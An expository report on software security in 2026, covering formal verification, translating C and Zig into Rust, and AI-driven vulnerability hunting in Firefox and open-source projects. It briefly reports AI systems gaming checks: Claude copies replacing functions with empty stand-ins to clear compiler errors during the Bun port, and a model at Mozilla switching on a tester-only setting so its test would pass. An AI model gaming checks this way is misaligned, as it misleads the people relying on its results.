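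Results from the first ten months support his claim that AI makes proofs easier to produce. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, used Claude Code to write most of the lean-zip compression library and its proofs in two months. Runtime Verification has proved that the part of Android's Binder driver that interprets incoming data can't crash, whatever a program sends it. The investment firm Paradigm used automated research to verify part of a compiler for smart contracts. According to Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, the proof shows that a compiled program always gives the same outputs as the original, but it doesn't cover fees or memory layout, and it models only one contract at a time.

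These projects are far from the mainstream. They concern blockchains, compression and the core of an operating system, where a bug can be extremely expensive or specialists enjoy the challenge. In slides for a June talk, the Lean project (2026) cautioned that turning code into statements to prove inside a proof assistant, as Aeneas and other tools do, "has not scaled so far". Ganguly and colleagues' longest example program has 67 lines, while the booking program in our example has 100,000. Models have improved so fast that this limit may not last, and Kleppmann gave no deadline for verification to become mainstream.

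The evidence is weaker for his hope that AI could also help translate between plain language and formal specifications. He thought the risk of losing subtleties in translation was manageable. Ma and colleagues found that 44 percent of the specifications a strong model wrote were inadequate, and Runtime Verification's engineers saw AI get specifications wrong when they verified code that isolates programs in Linux. Writing that specification was still worthwhile, because it led the engineers to a bug in how the code reads its input. Category Labs advises engineers to learn enough Rocq or Lean to judge whether a theorem is the right one, but a company that sells booking software to dental clinics may not have anyone who can.

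## Memory-safe languages and the translation of C into Rust

A company with no one who can judge a theorem can still choose a programming language that rules out memory errors. In a memory-safe language, a program never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to use. Java, Python and JavaScript are memory-safe largely because they track memory while the program runs, which slows it somewhat. C and C++ leave memory to the programmer. Most operating systems, browsers and phone firmware are written in them because such software has to be fast and control the hardware directly. Rust offers that speed and control, and its compiler does much of the checking before the program runs.

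### Two mistakes in C

If the dental booking program were written in C, the forgotten check on long names would look like this:

```
struct visitor {
    char name[64];
    char role;                // 'P' for patient, 'S' for staff
};

for (i = 0; typed[i] != 0; i++)
    v->name[i] = typed[i];    // nothing stops i at 63
```

C adds i to the address where the name starts and writes there without checking that i is within bounds, so the 65th character overwrites the role in an out-of-bounds write.

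A use-after-free is a mistake about time:

```
struct visitor *v = malloc(sizeof *v);    // a patient opens the page
free(v);                                  // the patient leaves
struct visitor *w = malloc(sizeof *w);    // a receptionist logs in
w->role = 'S';
if (v->role == 'S') show_records();       // the patient's old pointer
```

The function malloc reserves memory and free gives it back. The program may then reuse the same bytes for the receptionist while v still holds the old address. The patient's page then reads the receptionist's role and shows the records. In a real program, these steps may be thousands of lines apart and run in this order only when a visitor clicks at the wrong moment, so this kind of bug is hard to find by reading the code.

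### What the Rust compiler rejects

Rust stores the length of an array and checks every access against it. The check usually happens while the program runs, because the length of a name depends on what somebody types. The Rust version of the loop would stop the program at the 65th character. The receptionist would still have to restart it, but the stranger would get no records.

Rust catches the use-after-free earlier, when the programmer compiles the code. Every value has one owner, and Rust frees the memory when the owner goes away. Passing a value to a function usually gives it away, and the compiler rejects any later use of it:

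```
let v = Box::new(Visitor { role: b'P' });
drop(v);                                // gives v away and frees it
if v.role == b'S' { show_records(); }   // does not compile
```

A programmer can also lend a value by creating a reference to it. A reference can't outlive the owner, and while somebody is using a reference to read a value, nobody may change the value. This rule prevents a less obvious bug:

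```
let first = &queue[0];
queue.push(patient);                    // does not compile
call(first);
```

When a list outgrows its memory, the program moves it somewhere larger, and "first" would be left pointing at the old place.

These rules also forbid some correct programs, such as a list in which every entry points to both of its neighbors. Rust therefore has a keyword, "unsafe", that marks a block where the programmer may follow raw pointers, which have no owner, and call functions written in C. The compiler doesn't check that these operations are safe, but it still checks everything else in the block. If the programmer gets them wrong, both mistakes from the C examples become possible again, and the damage can appear in safe code far away. The advantage over C is that reviewers know which lines to suspect. *Kani*, Amazon's checker for Rust, looks for such errors. The Rust Foundation's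 *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a contest, started with Amazon in November 2024, to verify Rust's standard library.

### Android since 2019

Google has published the longest record of what happens when a large project changes languages. It began to support Rust in Android in 2021. In December 2022, Google (2022) reported that about 21 percent of new native code (C, C++ or Rust) was in Rust. Android then contained about 1.5 million lines of Rust, and nobody had found a memory-safety vulnerability in them. Google aimed to write new code in safe languages and leave the existing C and C++ mostly alone.

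Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell over the same period. The yearly counts come from ThreatDown and from Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer*, both of which relied on Google's data. The 2025 share comes from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), a post on Google's blog.

| Year | Share of Android's vulnerabilities due to memory safety | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
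| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected during the year) |
| 2025 | under 20% | |

The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell too, by more than four fifths, so their falling share was not just the result of other vulnerabilities rising. Google's Chromium browser project had barely begun to change languages by 2024, and memory errors still made up 70 percent of its serious security bugs. Android also gained other defenses in these years, so Rust may not explain the whole decline.

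Vulnerability density gives a more direct comparison. Google (2025) found 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line in Android's Rust than in its C and C++. In abraham's forum thread on *Rust in Android*, a reader gave the underlying figures as about 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++, and one potential vulnerability in 5 million lines of Rust. At the old rate, that much code would have had 5,000. One case is too few for a precise rate, but even if Rust's true rate were five times the observed one, it would still be about 1,000 times lower than the rate for C and C++. People have had more years to find bugs in the old code, which makes Rust look somewhat better than it is, though hardly by a factor of hundreds.

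Developers caught the one known case, CVE-2025-48530, before release, according to a forum summary of *Rust in Android*. Google also had to withdraw Rust changes a quarter as often and spent 25 percent less time reviewing them. If those figures hold elsewhere, Rust may be cheaper even for a company that doesn't care about security.

### Why old code gets safer

Android's memory errors declined even though the total amount of unsafe code kept growing. Google (2024) explained that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code and that the number in any given piece of code decays exponentially, as a 2022 USENIX Security study had also found. If vulnerabilities last λ years on average before somebody finds and fixes them, the fraction left after t years is e^(−t/λ).

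Suppose λ, the average lifetime of a vulnerability, is 2.5 years and programmers introduce 40 vulnerabilities a year. The program will settle at 40 × 2.5 = 100 vulnerabilities, where people fix old ones as fast as new ones appear. If the programmers then write all new code in a safe language, the 100 fall to 45 after two years and 14 after five, even if nobody rewrites the old code. If they instead cut new unsafe code to a quarter of the previous rate, the number settles at 25. In this second case, the number of vulnerabilities falls even though the amount of unsafe code grows every year.

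Google concluded in 2024 that the benefit of rewriting code shrinks as the code ages, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This advice was reasonable when an expert needed months to find a vulnerability in old code.

But the decay curve is based only on vulnerabilities that somebody found. Suppose the program also has 20 that nobody working by hand would ever find. After ten years, fewer than two of the original 100 are left and the record looks excellent, but the program still has about 22. The 20 hidden ones did no harm as long as attackers couldn't find them either. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) gives an example of old code that stayed dangerous. The Linux function that reads a USB camera's description of itself had a buffer overflow in 2008 and an out-of-bounds write in 2024. Attackers used the second to unlock phones.

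AI makes it cheap to search old code for vulnerabilities. An August 2026 post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) estimated that checking one's own code with AI takes "a few dollars and an evening", and warned that otherwise somebody else would do it. Writing new code in safe languages still makes sense, because it avoids adding memory-safety bugs. Leaving old code alone is harder to justify, because it was partly protected by being tedious to search. Its owners can search it with AI before attackers do, which would make its vulnerabilities decline faster than ever, or they can rewrite it. AI has also made rewriting cheaper, so Google's 2024 conclusion may not hold for code that handles data from strangers.

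### Translating C

C2Rust, a tool from the company Immunant, translates C into Rust by fixed rules. Given a one-line C function that sets a visitor's role, it produces something like this:

```
pub unsafe extern "C" fn set_role(mut v: *mut visitor,
                                  mut r: libc::c_char) {
    (*v).role = r;
}
```

The result compiles and does what the C did. If v points to freed memory, the Rust code causes the same memory error as the C, because the tool kept the raw pointer and marked the function unsafe.

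Better translation rules alone can't turn C into safe Rust, because C code often doesn't record information that Rust's types require. In C, a function parameter declared as "struct visitor *v" may mean that the function now owns the visitor, that it has borrowed the visitor temporarily, that v points to the first of many visitors, or that there may be no visitor. Rust has a different type for each, so a translator has to work out from the rest of the program which one the programmer meant. Some C programs also use memory in ways that no safe Rust type allows, and somebody has to redesign them.

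Rule-based translation can produce safe Rust if the C is written in a restricted enough style. Firefox's implementation of *SHA-2*, a family of algorithms that reduce data to a short fingerprint, is in safe Rust. A tool compiled it from the verified C code of HACL*, which is written in such a style.

Language models can read the names, comments and callers and guess what the code is meant to do, as a programmer would. In 2024 DARPA, which also paid for the helicopter tests, started a program called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). Its goal is Rust like a skilled programmer would write, so the function above wouldn't qualify. A language model can guess wrong, though, whereas C2Rust applies the same rules every time.

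Tests catch some wrong guesses but often leave much of a large program untested. Differential fuzzing sends the same random inputs to the C and Rust versions and compares the results. Google's security team used it when AI rewrote giflib, a library that reads GIF images, in Rust. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the new version is as fast as the old, but people still had to supervise the translation. *RustAssure* (2025) points out that two correct versions can return different values, such as memory addresses. It therefore compares the functions symbolically, using formulas instead of particular numbers.

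Klaus, who works at Runtime Verification, combined several of these checks on the Linux camera function. With help from language models at every step, her team copied the C out of the kernel, rewrote it in safe Rust and ran both versions on 54,019 inputs. One early disagreement arose because the team had compiled the C without a setting that the kernel uses, which changed how the compiler optimized it. After they fixed this, the two versions agreed on every input. When the team deliberately put the 2024 mistake back into both, the C wrote outside its memory and the Rust stopped.

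Then they found that both versions computed the same wrong number. The function calculates the size of a video frame as bits per pixel × width × height, divided by 8, and the product before division has to fit into 32 bits. If a malicious camera claims 24 bits per pixel and a frame of 32,768 × 32,768 pixels, the product is exactly 6 × 2³², which wraps around to 0. This causes no memory error, but video setup fails, and kernels that treat warnings as fatal can crash. A faithful translation should preserve such bugs, and this one did. Another user had reported the bug ten days earlier.

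The team also began to prove in Lean that the Rust code can't stop unexpectedly on a well-formed camera description. They proved the central part, that the counting pass never counts fewer entries than the next pass writes. The 2024 vulnerability came from such an undercount. Four lemmas were still unproved in August 2026.

### Bun in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser and gets over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a newer language that leaves memory management to the programmer, much as C does. In May 2026 he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, which took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the same work would have taken three engineers about a year.

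His reason was a growing list of bugs. He prints a sample of 13 fixes from one release, of which four were for use-after-frees, two for out-of-bounds accesses and one for freeing the same memory twice. Several of these bugs occurred when a user's own code ran in the middle of an operation and changed something Bun was still using, as in the queue example above.

Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude. Claude then proposed an owner and a lifetime for every field of every data structure, which the old code did not specify. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code and two others looked for faults, seeing only the change. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors. At one point the copies were removing errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, and Sumner had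 to tell the reviewers to reject this.

The translation then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks on each main platform. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked for either version. Few projects have a comparable test suite, and without these tests nobody could have known whether the million new lines worked.

The compiler missed some memory errors. In one case, the Rust code called a C library to close a connection. The library does this a moment later and frees the memory itself, but Rust had already freed it when the function ended. The compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer, so it missed the error, but one of the copies of Claude reviewing the code caught it.

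Users and developers have since found 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version and failed in the new one. Sumner says his team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently:

- Zig always runs the code inside an "assert". Rust removes a "debug_assert!" from the finished product, along with anything inside it. The translation had put a necessary step there, so refreshing a page automatically worked in test builds and sometimes failed for users.
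- When a text had an odd number of bytes where pairs were expected, the old code ignored the last byte and the Rust crashed.
- The translation copied an old mistake that wrote one place past the end of a list, and a second error made it reachable in real projects. Rust stopped the program. Zig, as Bun compiled it for Mac and Linux, would have written past the end.

In the last case Rust turned a possible vulnerability into a crash, as it is designed to do. But the port's effect on security is still largely unmeasured. Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs that the last Zig version had, ranging from crashes to miscolored help text, but doesn't say how many were vulnerabilities. About 4 percent of the Rust is in unsafe blocks, Bun still depends on large C and C++ libraries, and the 11 rounds of security review after the port used Anthropic's own tool. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner,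 so it has an interest in the port looking successful. At least one claim has outside support. Willison (2026), a programmer, looked inside his copy of Claude Code and found signs that it runs on the new version.

Translating the 100,000-line booking program at Bun's price of 31 cents per line would cost $31,000, or about $15 per clinic. A proof at seL4's rate would cost more than $12,000 per clinic. Before translating, the company would need tests good enough to show that the new program still books appointments.

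### Proving that the translation is faithful

KEQ, a tool from Runtime Verification, replaces the tests with a proof that the old and new code give the same result on every input. An earlier tool of the same name, which Kasampalis (2021) describes, checked two steps of the LLVM compiler. It takes a mathematical definition of each language and a list of matching points in the two programs, which may work differently between those points.

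Suppose a C loop and a Rust loop both add up a list. The matching points could be the start of each pass, where both loops should be at the same entry with the same subtotal. The tool assumes that they match there, runs one pass of each loop on symbols, and checks that they match again. If they also match at the start of the first pass, they match for a list of any length, by the same induction that showed the two Fibonacci programs to be equal.

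In November 2026 Runtime Verification announced that it had extended KEQ from small pairs of C and Rust functions to the SHA-256 code in RustCrypto and in OpenSSL, a C library that much of the internet uses. Like other cryptographic code, SHA-256 is convenient to prove things about, and it doesn't use memory in complicated ways, but Bun has neither advantage. KEQ also proves only that two programs behave the same, so it would have accepted the camera function with its frame size of 0.

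### Who is migrating

The US National Security Agency advised organizations in 2022 to use memory-safe languages where possible. In June 2024 the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, reported that more than half of critical open-source projects were written in languages that are not memory-safe. That October they asked, but did not require, makers of existing products to publish a memory safety plan by 1 January 2026.

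Google has gone furthest among the large companies. By November 2025, Rust had overtaken C and C++ in Android's own code, according to *Google can't get enough of Rust for Android OS* (Bovenizer, 2025). For firmware, the software built into a device's chips, SecurityWeek describes a plan to use Rust first for new and high-risk code, with a thin layer of Rust between that code and the old C. Google took this approach with the Pixel 10 phone's modem in April 2026. It used Rust to replace the code that reads responses from the domain name system, the internet's address book, and left tens of megabytes of C and C++ around it (BGR, *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*). Microsoft is adding verified Rust to SymCrypt, its cryptographic library.

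Google can't migrate code that belongs to others. In March 2026 it warned that attackers were probably exploiting a memory-corruption flaw that affected more than 200 kinds of Qualcomm chip, according to Computer Weekly's *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack*. Independent app developers also get less help. A reader in abraham's thread complained that Google's toolkit for writing fast parts of apps officially supports only C and C++.

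### What a safe language leaves open

Over 80 percent of the vulnerabilities in Android are now unrelated to memory safety. Rust will compile the booking program even if it lets any logged-in patient open any other patient's file. Lovable, a service for building apps with AI, had a similar flaw in 2026 that let any user read any other user's project. That spring, intruders also got into the hosting company Vercel through an outside AI tool that had too much access, and the password manager Bitwarden shipped a backdoor that came in through a compromised component. Runtime Verification lists all three incidents. None of them required an out-of-bounds write, and neither would an attack using a receptionist's password.

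Rust programs also stop when they detect an error, so an attacker may be able to shut down a service by sending it bad data. They contain ordinary mistakes in logic and arithmetic too, as libcrux's wrong SHA-3 results showed. *Kani* found six previously unknown bugs in industrial Rust projects after engineers specified what the functions were supposed to do.

AI can also look for these bugs. Davidoff (2026), who leads the Rust project's Secure Code Working Group, writes in *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code* that he used GPT-5.5 to find dozens of problems of varying severity in widely used packages already written in Rust, the safer language.

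## AI that finds and repairs bugs in open-source code

A project that can neither prove its code correct nor rewrite it can still use AI to find and fix bugs. In the race model described earlier, developers repair every bug they find. In practice, a finding must go through several more steps before it is repaired, and many get stuck along the way.

### From suspicion to repair

Mozilla's engineers first asked older models, such as GPT-4, to read risky parts of Firefox and report vulnerabilities, but got too many false alarms for the method to be practical. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), this changed once models could write and run tests to check whether a suspected bug was real.

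One of the bugs Mozilla found this way was in how Firefox handles tables on web pages. A table cell can span several rows, and setting its row span to 0 makes it span all the remaining rows. Firefox stores the span in 16 bits, which can hold at most 65,535, so it limits how many rows a cell may span. A span of 0 bypassed this limit, and a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed the 16 bits. Fuzzers had missed the bug for years.

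A pipeline that finds and fixes such a bug has eight steps, and each can lose findings:

1. Choose a target. Mozilla gives each copy of the model one file to search, which people and automated signals help to pick. Bugs in files that nobody picks stay hidden.
2. Form a hypothesis. The prompt tells the model that this part of the code contains a bug and asks for a test that triggers it. The model misses any bug it doesn't think of.
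3. Confirm the bug by running the test. Bugs that don't produce a crash tend to drop out here.
4. Remove duplicates. A careless comparison can merge two different bugs that crash in the same place.
5. Rate the severity. People fix the worst bugs first, so a serious bug with a low rating may wait a long time.
6. Write a patch. Some patches stop the crash without removing its cause.
7. Test the patch. Some break another feature and have to go back.
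8. Have a person accept it. The maintainers, who are responsible for a project's code, may lack time, want a different repair or disagree that the behavior is a bug.

Confirming bugs made the biggest difference to Mozilla. The model's test runs in a version of Firefox with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead describes the criterion as "either you trigger Address Sanitizer or you don't". If the model hasn't triggered it, the pipeline prompts the model to keep working. Mozilla saw fewer than 15 false alarms. Most occurred because the model had changed a condition to make its test succeed, for example by switching on a setting meant only for testers.

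This works best for memory errors. Someone still has to specify what the program must not do in order to catch faults that cause no crash, like the self-transfer bug. Mozilla's pipeline did find some bugs that required this kind of judgment. In one, a hijacked web page could send any image to the privileged part of the browser to be set as desktop wallpaper, and the model had to work out that the privileged part shouldn't trust the image.

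### A contest without maintainers

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested how well AI systems could find and patch vulnerabilities in real open-source programs without human help. The organizers had planted vulnerabilities in the programs, so they knew what there was to find. By DARPA's count, the seven finalist teams' systems together found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. They also found 18 real ones and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152.

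On these figures, about one planted vulnerability in five was found but not successfully patched. The cost is very low, but it is for programs that the organizers knew contained bugs, whereas a search of real code may find nothing. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) puts the cost of finding a vulnerability worth acting on with Mythos at a few thousand dollars.

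DARPA had the finalists publish their systems as open source and offered more prize money for using them in critical software. Trail of Bits, which finished second, released its system under the name Buttercup. Any project can therefore use these tools and pay only for the computing. But the contest left out the last step, in which a project's maintainers review a patch, accept it and maintain the code afterwards. A scoring system judged the patches instead.

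### Firefox from February to November

Firefox has a paid security team, so it shows what happens when people can keep up with the bugs AI finds. Early in 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the browser's code. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and led to 112 reports. Of these, 22 were security bugs, 14 of them high-severity. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, each report came with a small test case that let engineers reproduce the problem quickly, and they began adding fixes within hours.

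Mozilla then found 271 bugs with Mythos and fixed them in Firefox 150. Of these, 180 were of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In all, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423. AI found roughly four fifths of the month's total, including bugs that Mythos found for other releases and bugs that other models found. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla's engineers mention working long days.

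The series then continued like this:

| Version | Released in 2026 | Count | What Mozilla counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 24 February | 22 | Security bugs found with Opus 4.6 |
| 150 | April | 271 | Security bugs found with Mythos |
| 153 | 21 July | 63 | Advisory entries, three of which bundle several bugs |
| 154 | 18 August | 58 | Advisory entries, four of which bundle several bugs |
| 159 | 27 October | 167 | Advisory entries, with internally found bugs listed singly |
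| 161 | 24 November | 110 | Vulnerabilities fixed |

Mozilla (2026) credited OpenAI with three of the entries for Firefox 153 in July and five for Firefox 154 in August. The August figure comes from IBTimes Australia's *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules, One-Click Fire Button* (2026).

The jump between August and October is partly due to a change in how Mozilla lists bugs. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) announced that the company would stop bundling the memory errors its own staff find. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, add that Firefox has been released more often since September, so each version now includes fewer weeks of fixes. They also warn against using such counts to measure security. Still, the 167 entries for Firefox 159 cover two weeks and are several times the number of bugs Mozilla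 fixed in a whole month of 2025.

Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026), a Turkish report, breaks down the advisory for Firefox 159, which fixed 167 vulnerabilities. Mozilla's own staff reported 102 of them, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24. Use-after-frees, which Rust's ownership rules prevent in safe code, made up 97 of the 167. Mozilla rated 108 entries high severity and none critical.

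OpenAI's entries rose from nine in Firefox 158 to 41 two weeks later. Mozilla credits 34 of those to Codex Security, an AI agent that searches software for vulnerabilities, and seven to Amy Burnett, a researcher at the company. OpenAI opened the agent to paying customers in March 2026 and later made it part of Daybreak, its counterpart to Anthropic's program for defenders. In November OpenAI announced that a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities and that the company had sent Mozilla suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The 81 may include some of the 41 that Mozilla credited to OpenAI.

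### Are the defects running out?

Any program that stops changing has a finite number of bugs, so Mozilla's claim that bugs are finite matters only if few enough remain to find them all. If Mythos had found nearly all of them in April, most of the bugs in the autumn releases should have been in code written since then.

Mozilla's spring search with Mythos appears to have missed about half of the 167 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159, including two thirds of the 41 reported by OpenAI. Mozilla still maintains Firefox ESR 115, a version for old computers that dates from July 2023 and gets repairs but almost no new features. On the day it released Firefox 159, it also fixed 80 vulnerabilities in ESR 115, 27 of them reported by OpenAI. Unless an earlier repair introduced them, those bugs were at least three years old, so they were already in Firefox when Mozilla searched it with Mythos. This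 estimate assumes that the two releases mostly fixed the same bugs, as they usually do.

Mozilla had warned in May that it hadn't "bottomed on all the latent bugs" and that its scans concentrated on particular files and functions, so the missed bugs may have been in code that nobody had examined. If Mythos instead examined the right code and missed them, that would be worse for Mozilla's argument, because it would mean that the browser has many of the hard bugs described earlier. The public figures don't show which happened.

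In July, Mozilla also fixed two flaws for which exploit code was already public, according to The Hacker News' *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws* (2026). Mozilla rated both critical, a label it reserves for bugs that are publicly known or being exploited by attackers, though it knew of no attacks using these two. Outsiders could evidently still find serious bugs three months after the clean-up.

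But the age of the bugs also supports Mozilla. Firefox ESR 153, which dates from July 2026, received 145 fixes on the same day as Firefox 159, so only about 22 of Firefox 159's 167 fixes could be for bugs added since then. Most of the work in October was fixing older bugs, which can run out. Firefox 161 had 110 fixes, which might be the start of a decline or might only mean that Mozilla searched less that fortnight.

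ESR 115 is a cleaner test because its code hardly changes. If Mozilla is right, the number of vulnerabilities that better models find in it should fall toward zero. If each new model finds another 80, ESR 115 has many more vulnerabilities than Mozilla hoped. The test will be short because support for ESR 115 ends in March 2027.

Mozilla also reduces the supply of exploitable bugs by changing Firefox's design. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior, so Mozilla's engineers made the templates unchangeable by default. In the logs, they later saw many attempts by the models to escape this way, all of which failed.

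### Project Glasswing's open-source scan

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give Mythos to organizations that maintain critical software, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Separately from these partners, Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May, the results stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
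| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Fixed | 97 |

The reports went to 281 projects. Anthropic cautioned that it had counted only the fixes it knew of, according to Alan Coopersmith, who quoted the company when he posted its figures to a security mailing list (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). Maintainers may have fixed others without telling anyone.

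The reviewers confirmed 90.8 percent of the candidates they examined, but that rate can't be assumed to hold for the other 21,119. Help Net Security relays a warning from Echo, a company that sells software supply chain security, that the reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample. Anthropic's figures support this. Reviewers examined 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates the model had rated high or critical, but only about 148 of the 16,817 with lower ratings, or fewer than one in a hundred.

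If 90.8 percent of the unreviewed candidates were real, the scan would have found about 20,900 vulnerabilities in all, compared with about 10,200 if only 40 percent were. Either total would be remarkable, but maintainers would have to read thousands of false reports. Anthropic could narrow the range by having its reviewers check only a few hundred candidates picked at random.

Bruce Schneier also wrote, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that there was "something fishy about the data" when the program found so many vulnerabilities and almost nobody patched them. He criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Some of the secrecy has an innocent explanation, since publishing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking most of the claims.

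### Severity shrinks on review

The reviewers confirmed that 1,587 of the 1,752 candidates rated high or critical were real, but they agreed with that rating for only 1,094, or 62.4 percent of the 1,752. Ratings fell further for published vulnerabilities. By May, 27 of Mythos's findings had a CVE number, the public identifier for a vulnerability. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, 15 high, four medium and none low. The ratings from independent scoring and the affected maintainers were one critical, 16 high, eight medium and two low. Mythos had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one.

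For example, Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which companies use to run long automated jobs, as critical because an attacker could take control of other customers' jobs. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10. The attacker would already need a privileged internal credential, and could reach only jobs whose names they knew. The model can tell from the code what an attacker with the credential could do, but how hard the credential is to get depends on how people run the software.

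Mozilla mostly avoids this argument. It rates a bug high if the crash suggests memory corruption and normal browsing could trigger it. It generally doesn't check whether anyone could build an exploit, because its engineers would rather spend the time fixing the next bug. The 180 high-severity bugs in Firefox 150 are therefore not 180 ways to take over a computer, and a single one usually isn't enough to compromise the browser. Generous ratings make sense for a project that intends to fix everything, but a volunteer with time for three repairs this month needs ratings that show which three bugs matter most.

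### The queue in front of the maintainers

By May the maintainers had become the bottleneck. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs Anthropic disclosed to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The queue has grown since. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in September. By 2 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), findings had risen by nearly 12,000 to 37,966, and recorded fixes by 15 to 217. Findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,654 over the same period.

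Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of its reviewed findings are real, given how many it has withdrawn or marked as duplicates. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, but his criticism relies on Anthropic's own public ledger. The 94.2 percent figure can still be right, because a duplicate may be a real bug even though it doesn't give anyone a new one to fix.

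The newest figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), which reported on 30 November that Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629. That is almost three times the 217 patches in the ledger four weeks earlier, but the increase may come from a different way of counting. About seven in eight of the vulnerabilities still had no confirmed patch.

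If the booking company's scans still found 30 percent of the remaining vulnerabilities each time, but its programmers could fix only one in ten of those, about 54 of the original 100 vulnerabilities would be left after 20 scans, compared with 0.08 in the earlier table. An attacker with the same tool would find some of them on the first attempt.

Some of the reports in the queue don't describe real vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program that runs inside many other products. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity.

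Curl is only one project, and the results there may have been so poor because its code has been examined unusually closely. Suppose a scanner flags nine in ten vulnerable functions and one in a hundred harmless ones. In a program with 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, it reports 90 real bugs and 99 false ones. Once the developers have fixed those 90, the next scan reports nine real bugs and about 100 false ones. The better a project's code is, the larger the share of its maintainers' reviewing time that goes to false reports. If bugs are finite, this is another reason the last ones will take a lot of work to find, except where a crash can confirm them automatically.

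Anthropic has responded by passing some of the checking to maintainers. In October it told them that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate bugs by hand. It has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything, and now offers a scanner that lets projects request a search and sort the results themselves. Garrity objects that this shifts the burden onto the people Glasswing promised to help. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort reports.

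Mozilla's security team announced changes to the rewards it pays for bug reports in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026), because it was receiving more and more reports produced with AI. The program now favors new kinds of findings and those with the greatest impact.

Companies seem to repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic reports that customers used its Claude Security product to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and that it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These figures are self-reported, and some of the issues may be minor. The contrast with open source is still plausible, because a company can order its staff to fix bugs but an open-source project can't order its volunteers to.

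In January 2027, Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, compared with the usual 90 days. If each patch takes two weeks, a maintainer who handles serious reports one at a time could finish about two before the details of the rest became public.

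## Getting repairs onto running systems, and who pays

Schneier agreed with Mozilla that AI favors defenders, but only if they can patch quickly and get the patches to users. AI makes this condition harder to meet because it helps attackers exploit a published patch during the patch gap, before users have installed it.

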